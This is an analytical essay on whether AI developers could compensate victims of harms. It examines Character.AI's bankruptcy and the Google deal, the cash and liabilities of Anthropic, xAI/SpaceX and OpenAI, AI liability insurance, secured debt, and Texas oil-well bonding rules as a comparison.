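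If a parent gives its AI subsidiary only $2 billion from the start and never removes assets from it, there is no transfer for a court to undo. The victims would have to persuade a court to pierce the corporate veil or prove that the parent itself was at fault.

These rules also favor developers that don't investigate their models' risks. Gropper held Kerr-McGee's failure to study Tronox's finances against it, but only because everyone knew about the old liabilities. An AI developer that has found evidence that its model could cause a disaster will find it harder to defend a large dividend than one that never looked. Owners who want to move money out of victims' reach therefore have reason to do it early, before safety tests or lawsuits reveal how dangerous the models are.

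## Character.AI: an AI developer in bankruptcy

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with artificial characters, many of them modeled on celebrities or fictional figures. Its maker, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after families and state governments alleged that its chatbots had harmed children. Two years earlier, Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal in which it hired the company's founders but did not take on its liabilities. The money therefore appears to have left the company before the claims arrived, although no court has found the deal improper.

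### The agreement with Google

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had both worked on AI at Google, founded Character.AI in 2021. In 2023 it raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). In August 2024 it made an agreement with Google, summarized by Potter Anderson (2024), a law firm that advised Google. Google received a non-exclusive license to the company's language models, so Character.AI could keep using them. Both founders and some of the research team went to work for Google.

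If Google had merged with Character.AI, it would have taken on the company's debts, including whatever the company came to owe injured users. Google instead got much of what it wanted, without those debts, through a license and job offers.

Reuters' *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI* (2024) reported that the start-up would get an undisclosed amount of additional funding. The $2.7 billion figure comes from later press reports and from commentary such as Siegler's *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (2026). No reliable breakdown of who received the money seems to be public. TBPN Digest's *Character AI's dark side* (2025), a podcast summary and so a weak source, put the company's cash at $100 million in January 2025 and described it as employee-owned, which suggests that the outside investors had been paid off. Even if the company had spent another $100 million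 since August 2024, more than 90% of the reported price must have gone elsewhere, presumably to its shareholders.

Creditors might argue that the deal was a fraudulent transfer because the company gave up its technology while its shareholders got the money. The federal two-year limit for such claims ran out about ten weeks before the bankruptcy filing, but most states allow four years.

Unless creditors could prove intent, they would probably have to show that the deal left the company insolvent, which would be hard. One teenage user had died by suicide in February 2024, so his family may already have had a claim when Google made its agreement, but nobody had sued yet. A company with $100 million in cash could probably have paid the claims that a court would count at that date. Much of what Google gained was also researchers, who were never the company's property, and a court that undid the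 license could not order them to come back.

### Suing Google and the founders too

The teenager was 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. Her complaint alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. Other families accused the company of showing their children sexual content or encouraging self-harm or violence. One mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that her son had become paranoid, lost 20 pounds and cut himself in front of his siblings.

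Garcia also sued Google and both founders. All three had far more money than the company, and a court could hold them liable for their own conduct without piercing the corporate veil. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the claims against Google go forward, on the theories that Google had supplied a component of the product and had helped the company do wrong. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Google was responsible. The founders were still defendants that summer; Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records that one of them asked the judge in August to dismiss certain claims.

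Garcia's case settled, so it will not show whether Google or the founders would have had to pay. Law360's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC*, a page on a related Texas suit, reports that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle suits over injuries to minors, including two suicides. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) counts five cases, including Garcia's. MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reports that by the end of July the two companies had also signed settlements with minors in Colorado, which still needed a judge's approval. Garcia's case formally ended in October, the month of the bankruptcy.

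The amount Google contributed is not public, but it could matter a great deal to these families. If Character.AI still owed a family money when it filed for bankruptcy, that family became an unsecured creditor for that amount. Bankruptcy law also lets a failed company recover many of the payments it made to creditors in the 90 days before filing, so a family paid after mid-July might in principle have to return the money. Neither risk applies to money that came from Google.

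States have also sued. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the company and both founders as defendants. According to Jones, Kentucky alleges that the company did not get proper parental consent for children under 13 and used what minors told its chatbots to improve its models. Bankruptcy halts private lawsuits against the company. States can generally continue to enforce consumer protection law against it, but not collect money. Bankruptcy does not automatically protect the founders or Google. Under the *Purdue* ruling, a bankruptcy plan could not release them from victims' claims without the victims' consent.

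### Why the company ran out of money

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026. CNN reports that it listed assets of $50 million to $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. Even $100 million is less than 4% of what Google reportedly paid.

Chief executive Colin Adams described the company's finances in a court declaration. The table uses Koebler's figures from that declaration, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It shows the 2026 totals as monthly averages.

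| Item | $ million per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Highest revenue in any month, all sources | 5.3 |
| Loss, August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

The company cut its costs by renting cheaper chips, employing fewer people and adapting open-weight models (which anyone can download) instead of building its own. It also introduced advertising in 2025 and in-app purchases in 2026. But its computing bill alone was always higher than its best month's revenue.

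The company said that its high costs, together with potential liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators, had left it unable to support the business. Koebler reports that the company considered the business unsustainable even without the legal problems, and the figures support this. In 2026 computing and salaries cost about $9.5 million a month. If the company had earned its record monthly revenue every month and paid nothing for lawyers, settlements or anything else, it would still have lost about $4 million a month.

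Litigation may have hurt the company in ways this calculation misses. In late 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which probably cost it revenue. The lawsuits also made it harder to find a buyer. The company's banker approached 28 potential buyers, received one unusable offer, and blamed the lawsuits and regulators for the lack of interest (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). A company losing this much money might have struggled to attract buyers anyway.

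### Selling the app free of past claims

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code allows a bankrupt company to sell its property "free and clear" of claims. The buyer of an app then does not have to pay the people the app has already harmed, who can claim a share of the sale price instead. Suppose an app is worth $30 million and its past users have $100 million of injury claims. Nobody would buy the app if the claims came with it, but without them it might sell for $30 million, which the injured users would share with other creditors.

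The arrangement can therefore help victims, but they give up any share of the app's later profits. A sale also does not always protect the buyer from claims over the seller's conduct. After General Motors sold its business in bankruptcy in 2009, an appeals court allowed some owners of cars with faulty ignition switches to sue the new company, because the old one had not told them about the defect. Someone who did not know at the time of the sale that a Character.AI chatbot had harmed them might try a similar argument. The new owner would in any case be liable for harm that it caused.

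The company divided its sale into two parts. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) names Disney as the opening bidder, or "stalking horse", whose offer sets a minimum for other bidders. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims the company owns, but not for the app.

Disney had already hired the company's previous chief executive, Karandeep Anand, in September, and many of the technical staff followed. Disney budgeted $180 million for Character.AI staff, nine times the $20 million it offered for the company (Rijo, 2026: *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company*). As in 2024, a larger company wanted the staff more than anything the creditors could seize. Creditors have no claim on what a new employer pays people for their future work, so a developer's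 value can move out of victims' reach without any transfer of property.

The app itself drew an offer from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which was formed on November 13. Character.AI named it the opening bidder the next day, at $10 million in cash plus some assumed debts. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it reveal that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with $24.7 million in cash, as part of a package worth over $32 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

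### The attorneys general's objections

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale had to deal with child safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes this first filing by the states as a notice, not a formal objection. The states set nine conditions for a buyer. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) found that none of them appeared in the standard contract that the company drew up for the app. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated in October that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules.

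By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale. They said the company held chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belonged to minors. They asked the judge to exclude sensitive data and any models trained on it from the sale, citing cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This meets part of the objection, but deleting a child's chats does not remove their effect on a model already trained on them.

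These objections create a conflict between users who want privacy and users who want compensation. An app without its models would sell for much less, so if the states won completely, there could be less money for the injured. The states therefore do not necessarily represent the financial interests of people with injury claims, although that is not a good reason to sell data the company had no right to use.

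Judge Shannon has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, 2026, so neither is final. The company hopes to complete them around December 31. It has said it will close the app if no sale goes through.

### What injured users might receive

The two winning bids total $44.7 million in cash. Injured users who have not been paid rank behind any secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, which include lawyers' fees and running the app until the sale. If the company kept losing $8 million to $9 million a month, it would lose more than $20 million between its filing and the end of December, although it had some cash of its own and fewer staff to pay.

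Suppose the company has no secured loans, has $30 million left for unsecured creditors, and owes $50 million to creditors other than injured users. These are assumptions, because neither the final costs nor the total of injury claims is known.

| Injury claims ($ million) | Total unsecured debts ($ million) | Paid per dollar owed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 50 cents |
| 50 | 100 | 30 cents |
| 210 | 260 | 12 cents |

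The last row shows what would happen if one in a thousand of the 2.1 million minors' accounts led to a valid claim of $100,000. Any liability insurance, or money from Google or the founders, would improve these figures.

Some suppliers are likely to recover more than injured users. The sale includes 58 contracts for servers and other AI infrastructure, and when a buyer takes over a contract in bankruptcy, someone normally has to pay what the company already owes under it. The server providers may therefore recover in full, because Smirks and Pangs needs them to keep working, whereas it needs nothing from a child whom the app harmed. Creditors who chose to deal with a company thus have another advantage over those who did not, and it doesn't depend on collateral.

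### Did expected insolvency weaken its care?

Character.AI probably could not pay large injury claims in full by October 2026, but this does not prove that it had been less careful because it expected to avoid paying them. Computing costs, not damages, seem to have ruined the company. Its computing bills came due every month, while Garcia's case lasted two years and never reached trial. The cause of the failure matters little to the theory, because a company with a 50% chance of closing before a verdict, for any reason, has only about half as much reason to worry about that verdict. Adams wrote that the company had always struggled to make a profit, so its managers could have foreseen that it might fail.

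The timing of the best-known harm does not fit this explanation well. When Sewell Setzer died, investors had recently valued the company at $1 billion, and it had not yet made its agreement with Google. It could have paid damages for an ordinary injury and had a valuable future to lose. If it was careless then, ignorance of the danger or a rush to gain users seems a more likely reason than expected insolvency. It could not have compensated thousands of badly harmed users, but there is no evidence that its managers were thinking about claims on that scale.

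The company's visible precautions then increased as its finances got worse. It added messages directing users to mental health resources and barred minors from open-ended chats. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* also describes new content filters and age verification, which some users disliked. A simple version of the theory predicts the opposite. A small company that faces claims about as large as its assets may take a great deal of care, and the pattern is closer to that. But pressure from lawsuits, senators and attorneys general could explain it just as well.

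TBPN Digest, however, reports that Character.AI took romantic chatbots off its homepage before the Google deal and was recommending sexualized ones again by October 2024. Owners who have already been paid have less to lose from a scandal, which could explain the reversal. But the company may instead have wanted to look respectable while it negotiated, and then to win back its users. The report is also a podcast summary, which is weak evidence of the company's motives.

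Better evidence would come from the company's internal records. They might show managers rejecting a safety measure because the company could never pay the resulting damages, or paying shareholders early because of a warning about safety. A safety budget that shrank faster than other spending as cash ran low would also support the theory, especially if richer companies with similar chatbots did not make the same cuts. The company cut its staff, and many others left because they doubted it would survive, but no public figures show how many of the departing employees worked on safety.

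None of this evidence appears to be public. Creditors can ask a bankruptcy court to order a company to hand over its records, so some of it may still emerge. They would have the most reason to ask if they thought they could recover money from the 2024 agreement.

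## Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI: what claimants could collect

Character.AI listed at most $100 million in assets when it filed for bankruptcy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has more than a thousand times as much in cash alone. It could easily pay damages for the kind of injuries that families alleged against Character.AI, but a catastrophe could cost more than it has.

### Cash, debts and market value

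Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in an S-1, the form American companies file before first selling stock to the public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion at the end of June. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $131 billion, perhaps because it includes other investments. According to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks that held more cash.

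Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) then raised $81.3 billion in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The company planned to sell 97% of the shares itself, and earlier investors the rest (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It therefore probably has about $200 billion, give or take what it has earned and spent since June. At the IPO price of $83 a share, its total value was about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which implies a total value of about $1.75 trillion.

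xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* gives the group's cash and debt at the end of March 2026, before its own IPO. For OpenAI, reliable figures on cash and debt do not seem to be public. A sale of employees' shares in October 2025 valued it at $500 billion, which is now an old figure.

| | Anthropic | SpaceX, including xAI | OpenAI |
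|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $122 billion (June 2026) | $15.9 billion (March 2026) | No reliable figure |
| Raised later in IPO | $81.3 billion (November 2026) | $75 billion (June 2026) | – |
| Other assets | Little equipment: $0.5 billion of capital spending in the first half of 2026 | Rockets, satellites and data centers: $20.7 billion of capital spending in 2025 | No reliable figure |
| Debts and commitments | $895.4 billion of future purchases and leases (November 2026) | $29.1 billion of debt (March 2026) | No reliable figure |
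| Liability insurance | No figure reported | No figure reported | Up to $300 million (reported in 2025, disputed) |
| Market value | $1.5 trillion (November 2026) | $1.25 trillion (February 2026) | $500 billion (October 2025) |

Anthropic had also issued convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for stock. Mowshowitz considers them effectively converted already. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes Amazon's $8 billion of notes as turning into nonvoting preferred stock. Conversion helps potential victims, because noteholders would have shared the company's assets with them, whereas stockholders are paid only after them.

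### Harms of $1 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion

Anthropic has shown that it can pay claims of about $1 billion. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' copyright claims, and its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. SpaceX could also pay $1 billion from its cash, and OpenAI very probably could.

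Anthropic has enough cash to cover a $100 billion harm too, but its suppliers might have claims on the same money. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports commitments of $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments outside that total.

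Most of this is not yet debt, because Anthropic will owe the money only as its suppliers provide the computing. If a disaster ended its revenue, it would have to break these contracts, and the suppliers could claim damages. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of that value, or $441 billion. The suppliers would not recover the full amount, since a court would normally deduct what they could earn by renting the computers to someone else. Bankruptcy law also limits a landlord's claim for future rent, though a court might not treat a computing contract as a lease of a building. But if the disaster frightened customers away from AI in general, the suppliers might find few other renters, and their claims would be larger.

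The next table shows what victims would receive for each dollar of harm if Anthropic failed with $200 billion and no secured lenders.

| Suppliers' claims | Harm of $100 billion | Harm of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 cents | 20 cents |
| $200 billion | 67 cents | 17 cents |
| $400 billion | 40 cents | 14 cents |

The suppliers make the most difference to victims of the $100 billion disaster, who could lose more than half of what Anthropic owes them. If Anthropic's business survived, the company could pay these victims in full and keep its contracts. Victims of a $1 trillion disaster would lose at least 80% unless the company could raise much more money.

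SpaceX's cash in March and its IPO proceeds add up to about $91 billion, but it was spending heavily, with capital expenditure of $10.1 billion in the first quarter. To pay $100 billion, it would probably have to sell assets or new shares. It would have to pay only if it was itself liable, and it might not be liable for harm done by xAI.

### What insurance would add

Anthropic told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that a catastrophe could do more harm than any one insurer, or perhaps the whole industry, could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

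Companies list risks in an S-1 partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about insurance, because people in that business agree. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, said "we don't yet have enough capacity" for companies that provide AI models. Insurers can usually pay claims because few of their customers have losses at the same time. Kalinich worries that one mistake by an AI company could cause losses for a great many customers at once.

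*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* includes his comments and reports a disagreement over how much cover OpenAI's policy provides. One person familiar with the policy thought the cover was much lower than the reported figure of up to $300 million, but everyone the reporters asked agreed that it was far too little for a series of multibillion-dollar claims. Even $300 million would pay for only 30% of a $1 billion harm and 0.3% of a $100 billion one.

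Sellers reports that Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse someone for legal claims with no maximum. Software companies commonly indemnify business customers against copyright claims, so these promises may not cover most accidents. When an indemnity does cover an accident, the customer is better able to pay the people it harmed. But the customer also gains a claim on Anthropic, which could compete with the claims of people Anthropic injured directly.

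Insurers are becoming less willing to cover businesses that merely use AI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that most business liability policies are assumed to cover AI along with other risks, but that insurers appear ready to exclude some or all uses of it at renewal. If they do, a patient injured by a small clinic's AI system would have more reason to sue the developer, since the clinic might have no insurance for the claim. Many such claims would leave the developer with less money to compensate victims of a larger disaster.

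### Rented computers

Anthropic rents nearly all of its computing. It spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully, but its capital spending for the first half of the year was $482 million. If Anthropic failed, the companies that own the computers would take them back, and the victims could not sell them.

A developer sometimes leases its chips from a company that exists only to own them. That company borrows money to buy the chips, and the lender takes them as collateral. The developer's victims have no claim on the company's property, and the company can claim unpaid rent from the developer alongside them. *Anthropic's S-1*, an Augment newsletter article written while the filing was still confidential, mentions a reported lease of about $36 billion of chips that would stay off Anthropic's balance sheet.

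Leasing chips does not by itself make a developer poorer, because buying $36 billion of chips would leave it with $36 billion less in cash. Cash is also better for victims, because chips lose value quickly. Che and Spier (2005), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, discuss the same point about companies that sell their assets and lease them back. The sale protects the owners only if the cash then leaves the company, for example as dividends, share buybacks or higher salaries.

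There is little sign of this at Anthropic. Its cash has grown, and Mowshowitz notes that investors should expect no dividends. It also has an ordinary reason to rent computers, since cloud companies already own suitable data centers. But renting commits it to large payments far into the future, which could hurt victims more than its lack of equipment does.

Tully reports that Anthropic is starting to buy chips for some data centers that other companies run. Victims could claim the value of those chips. Cape Fear Advisors describe a credit facility from Amazon that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. But if Anthropic pledged its chips as collateral for a similar loan, the lender would collect their value first.

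### When secured debt makes owners more careful

Che and Spier begin with New York taxis in the 1990s, three decades after Walkovszky's accident. A medallion, the license to operate a cab, was worth about $275,000, but owners often borrowed so much against their medallions that accident victims could collect little. One man who was permanently disabled in an accident won $3.2 million but had to settle for $132,000.

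Letting victims collect before secured lenders could make owners less careful, as Che and Spier show with an example. An owner borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion that keeps its value, and earns another $200 from driving. There is a 10% chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm.

| | Lender collects first | Victims collect first |
|---|---|---|
| Amount the owner must repay | $300 | $333 |
| Owner keeps if there is no accident | $200 | $167 |
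| Owner keeps after an accident | $0 | $0 |
| Victims collect after an accident | $200 | $500 |

A lender that collects first is sure of getting its $300 back, so it charges no interest in this example. If victims collect first, the lender gets nothing after an accident and asks for $333 in repayment to cover that risk. The owner then has $167 to lose instead of $200, and less reason to prevent the accident. For a fixed amount of borrowing, secured debt therefore encourages more care, although it leaves victims with $300 less after an accident.

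But owners can choose how much to borrow. If this owner borrowed $500 against the medallion and the future earnings, he could spend $300 on the medallion and take $200 home immediately. An accident would cost him nothing, and the victims would get nothing. Che and Spier conclude that owners will borrow too much if lenders always collect first. They propose that secured lenders collect before victims only up to a set limit, and after them on anything above it. In their model, this works better than always putting victims first or making lenders pay for the harm that the owner can't cover.

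The benefit of secured debt almost disappears when accidents are rare. If the chance of an accident is 1% instead of 10%, a lender that ranks behind the victims asks for only $303. The owner then has $197 to lose, compared with $200 if the lender comes first. That difference would hardly change his behavior, but putting the lender first still leaves the victims with $300 less after an accident. For AI catastrophes, Che and Spier's result is therefore a weak reason to let secured lenders go first. Their warning about excessive borrowing is more relevant, because an owner who has already taken the money out has nothing to lose, however rare the accident is.

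### How SpaceX bought xAI

When two companies merge into one, the combined company owes whatever either of them owed. In a triangular merger, the buyer instead sets up a temporary subsidiary to merge with the target. Usually the target survives as a subsidiary of the buyer and keeps its own assets, contracts and debts.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 through two intermediary companies in Nevada, according to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits*. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. xAI's shareholders received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share. xAI had taken on at least $17 billion of debt since it bought the social network X in 2025, $12 billion of which came from X.

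The structure had tax and debt advantages unrelated to accident victims. xAI's shareholders could put off paying tax until they sold their new shares. The company also avoided having to repay its bondholders, who might have had a right to their money if xAI changed hands. One credit analyst thought the bond terms probably exempted a sale to another of Elon Musk's companies anyway, so the merger structure only removed any doubt about repayment.

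The arrangement also helps protect SpaceX from xAI's liabilities. A corporate lawyer told Reuters that such protection is a key reason to buy a business through a subsidiary. At the time, European authorities were investigating X over accusations that Grok had spread sexualized fake images of real women and children.

### Could xAI's victims reach SpaceX?

To pierce the corporate veil, victims would have to show that SpaceX had abused xAI's separate existence, and the merger itself is poor evidence of that. The merger had legitimate purposes, and xAI was already a large business with its own lenders. It also took nothing from people xAI had already injured, since before the merger they could have collected only from xAI. Kerr-McGee, in contrast, moved its best assets out of its existing creditors' reach.

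SpaceX's conduct after the merger could give victims a stronger case. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) said that xAI had little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. According to Morningstar, SpaceX's AI segment lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while the group spent $7.7 billion on AI equipment and facilities. Parent companies often support subsidiaries that lose money, and this is not improper. But a court would look closely at SpaceX's dealings with xAI and at how much capital it had given xAI.

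Who owns the new data centers could matter even more. If SpaceX owned them and rented them to xAI, people harmed by xAI could not seize them. If SpaceX instead lent xAI the money to build them and took the data centers as collateral, SpaceX would be a secured creditor and collect ahead of the victims. A bankruptcy court can move a parent's loan behind other debts, but usually only if the parent behaved unfairly.

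Outsiders would find it hard to check any of this. The AI segment in SpaceX's accounts may not match the legal boundaries of xAI. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained in June that SpaceX had left key details of the purchase out of its IPO filing (Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, 2026).

Victims might do better to prove that SpaceX was directly at fault, for example by showing that its own staff approved the release of a dangerous model. Under *Bestfoods*, Musk's position at both companies would not be enough by itself to prove this.

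SpaceX might also choose to pay a judgment against xAI even if no court ordered it to. Some of xAI's bonds rose from 107 to 113.5 cents on the dollar around the time of the deal, which suggests that investors expected SpaceX to support its new subsidiary. It would make sense for SpaceX to pay $1 billion to save a business worth $250 billion, but it would do better to let xAI fail than to pay $1 trillion. Paying $100 billion would make sense only if xAI, once free of the claim, was still worth more than that. The subsidiary structure therefore protects SpaceX mainly against the largest disasters, which are the most useful ones for it to prevent.

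### What a trillion-dollar company has to lose

If a disaster destroyed Anthropic, its shareholders would lose about $1.5 trillion, far more than the company has in cash. This seems to give them a strong reason to be careful about even a $1 trillion disaster. Claimants might not be able to collect that value, though, because most of it depends on future profits, which the same disaster might wipe out.

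That objection is largely correct about compensation. Victims can't collect profits that the company will never make, and it would be hard to sell new shares in a ruined business. Market value can also change quickly without any disaster. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Inquisitr, and its value at the IPO six months later was more than $500 billion higher.

The objection is much weaker for deterrence, because the shareholders lose the money whether or not the victims receive it. In the earlier example of a strictly liable developer, every $347 million of safety work halved the risk. If that developer's owners stood to lose $1.5 trillion, they would take at least as much care against a $1 trillion disaster as society would want. They would take too little care against a $10 trillion disaster, stopping when the risk was about 0.033%, almost seven times the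 ideal of 0.005%.

These owners might still take more risk than the calculation suggests, because it assumes that they would lose everything after a disaster. If nobody could prove whose model had caused the disaster, the responsible company might keep most of its customers and its value. Or governments might restrict every developer after a disaster at one of them. Each company would then have less to gain from being careful, because a rival's mistake could ruin it anyway.

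Caution can also be expensive. Anthropic warned investors that it might lose ground to competitors if it delayed or withheld a model for more testing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). If investors value the company highly because they expect it to stay ahead, falling behind could cost shareholders a great deal.

Anthropic's governance might make it more careful than its shareholders' financial interests alone would. Its prospectus describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its directors. These arrangements could matter when safety and profit conflict, but they do not give victims anything more to collect. Delaware law lets stockholders,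 but not the people the company harms, sue to enforce the balancing duty.

### Alphabet, start-ups and foreign developers

Alphabet, Google's parent, is better able than Anthropic to compensate victims. It had even more cash in June, and it earns most of its profits from search and advertising, which would probably survive a disaster caused by its Gemini models. Victims might then collect from those profits for years. Google runs both the search business and Gemini, so victims could probably reach most of the group's wealth without suing Alphabet itself. A $1 trillion judgment could still force Alphabet to sell businesses or large amounts of stock.

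A small start-up may be unable to pay for even a few serious injuries. A $1 billion judgment would have been at least ten times the assets Character.AI listed. A start-up can build a powerful product cheaply by adapting an open-weight model, so its assets may be very small compared with the harm it could do. It may also have few future profits to protect.

A foreign developer may be rich and still hard to collect from. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, someone uses the model to attack American hospitals, and the hospitals win a judgment against the company in an American court. They could seize its American bank accounts and money that American customers owe it. If it had neither, they would have to ask courts elsewhere to enforce the judgment, and those courts might refuse. The company would not be strictly judgment-proof, because it could pay, but the hospitals might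 receive no more than if it were insolvent. The threat of losing access to the American market would give the company some reason to take care, unless it had no plans to do business there.

Most of the people who could suffer from an American developer's mistake also live abroad. They may be able to sue at home, but if the developer keeps nearly all of its cash in the United States, they would need an American court's help to collect. Many American states enforce foreign judgments for compensation if the foreign court had jurisdiction and followed fair procedures. Victims abroad could therefore collect from the developer, but they would have to pay for a second set of lawyers, and other creditors might collect first.

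## Texas oil wells: requiring firms to hold capital, bonds or insurance

A government can require a firm to show in advance that it could pay for an accident, instead of pursuing its owners afterward. New York did this by requiring every taxi to carry $10,000 of insurance. Shavell (2005) mentions similar American rules for construction, banking and the transport of hazardous waste in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Texas extended such a rule to its whole oil and gas industry in 2002, and the results are some of the best evidence on how these rules work.

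### Bonds for every producer

When a well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it, because an open well can leak methane or contaminate groundwater. Plugging brings in no money, so an operator with few assets may prefer to go out of business. That leaves an orphan well, one with no solvent owner, which the state may eventually have to plug.

From March 2002, every producer in Texas had to post a bond or equivalent security, such as a letter of credit or a cash deposit. A bond is an outside company's promise to pay if the producer fails to meet its obligations. That company can then try to recover the money from the producer, so it has a reason to check in advance whether the producer is solvent and careful. Premiums depended on a producer's ability to cover environmental costs and on its safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

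Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the introduction of the rule as a natural experiment. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, in a month the state had assigned. So for a year, bonded and unbonded producers sold into the same market and differed little except in their renewal dates. Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana, where the rule did not apply.

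### Who left the industry

About 16% of producers left the industry in the rule's first year, compared with the roughly 10% that would normally have left. The table gives exit rates by producer size from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. The rates cover producers active before 1997, and the revenue limits are in 2010 dollars.

| Size of producer | Annual revenue up to about | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the rule's first year |
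|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | $27,000 | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | $86,000 | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Third fifth | $251,000 | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | $1.05 million | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | $2.27 billion | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Most of the wells kept producing under new owners. Among the smallest three fifths of producers, 15.6% of leases changed hands that year, compared with 9.0% in the surrounding years. Small producers' output fell by about 5% when they became bonded, while license renewals in other years had no measurable effect. Boomhower found that most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The production that stopped was high-cost, and its harm to society may have exceeded its benefit.

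### What happened to wells and water

Producers leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month in total before the rule took effect and about 3 a month afterwards. Among small producers that left, the number of orphan wells per hundred leases operated fell by about two thirds, from roughly nine.

Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter across the state. The fall was concentrated among small producers, and the American Economic Association's summary reports no meaningful change among large ones. Violations fell both because small producers took more care and because the producers with the worst records tended to leave.

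Blowouts, in which operators lose control of a well's pressure, fell by 69% relative to the number of drilling rigs. This result is less certain because half of the blowout records lack the number that would link them to a particular operator, so Boomhower could only compare statewide totals before and after the law passed. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated fall to 51%.

Boomhower estimates that an average orphan well causes about $120,000 of harm, mostly because of the risk to groundwater, but warns that this figure depends on many strong assumptions. If the estimate is roughly right, the harm from one abandoned well exceeded what a producer in the smallest fifth earned in four years. Some of these firms were probably in business only because they did not expect to pay for plugging.

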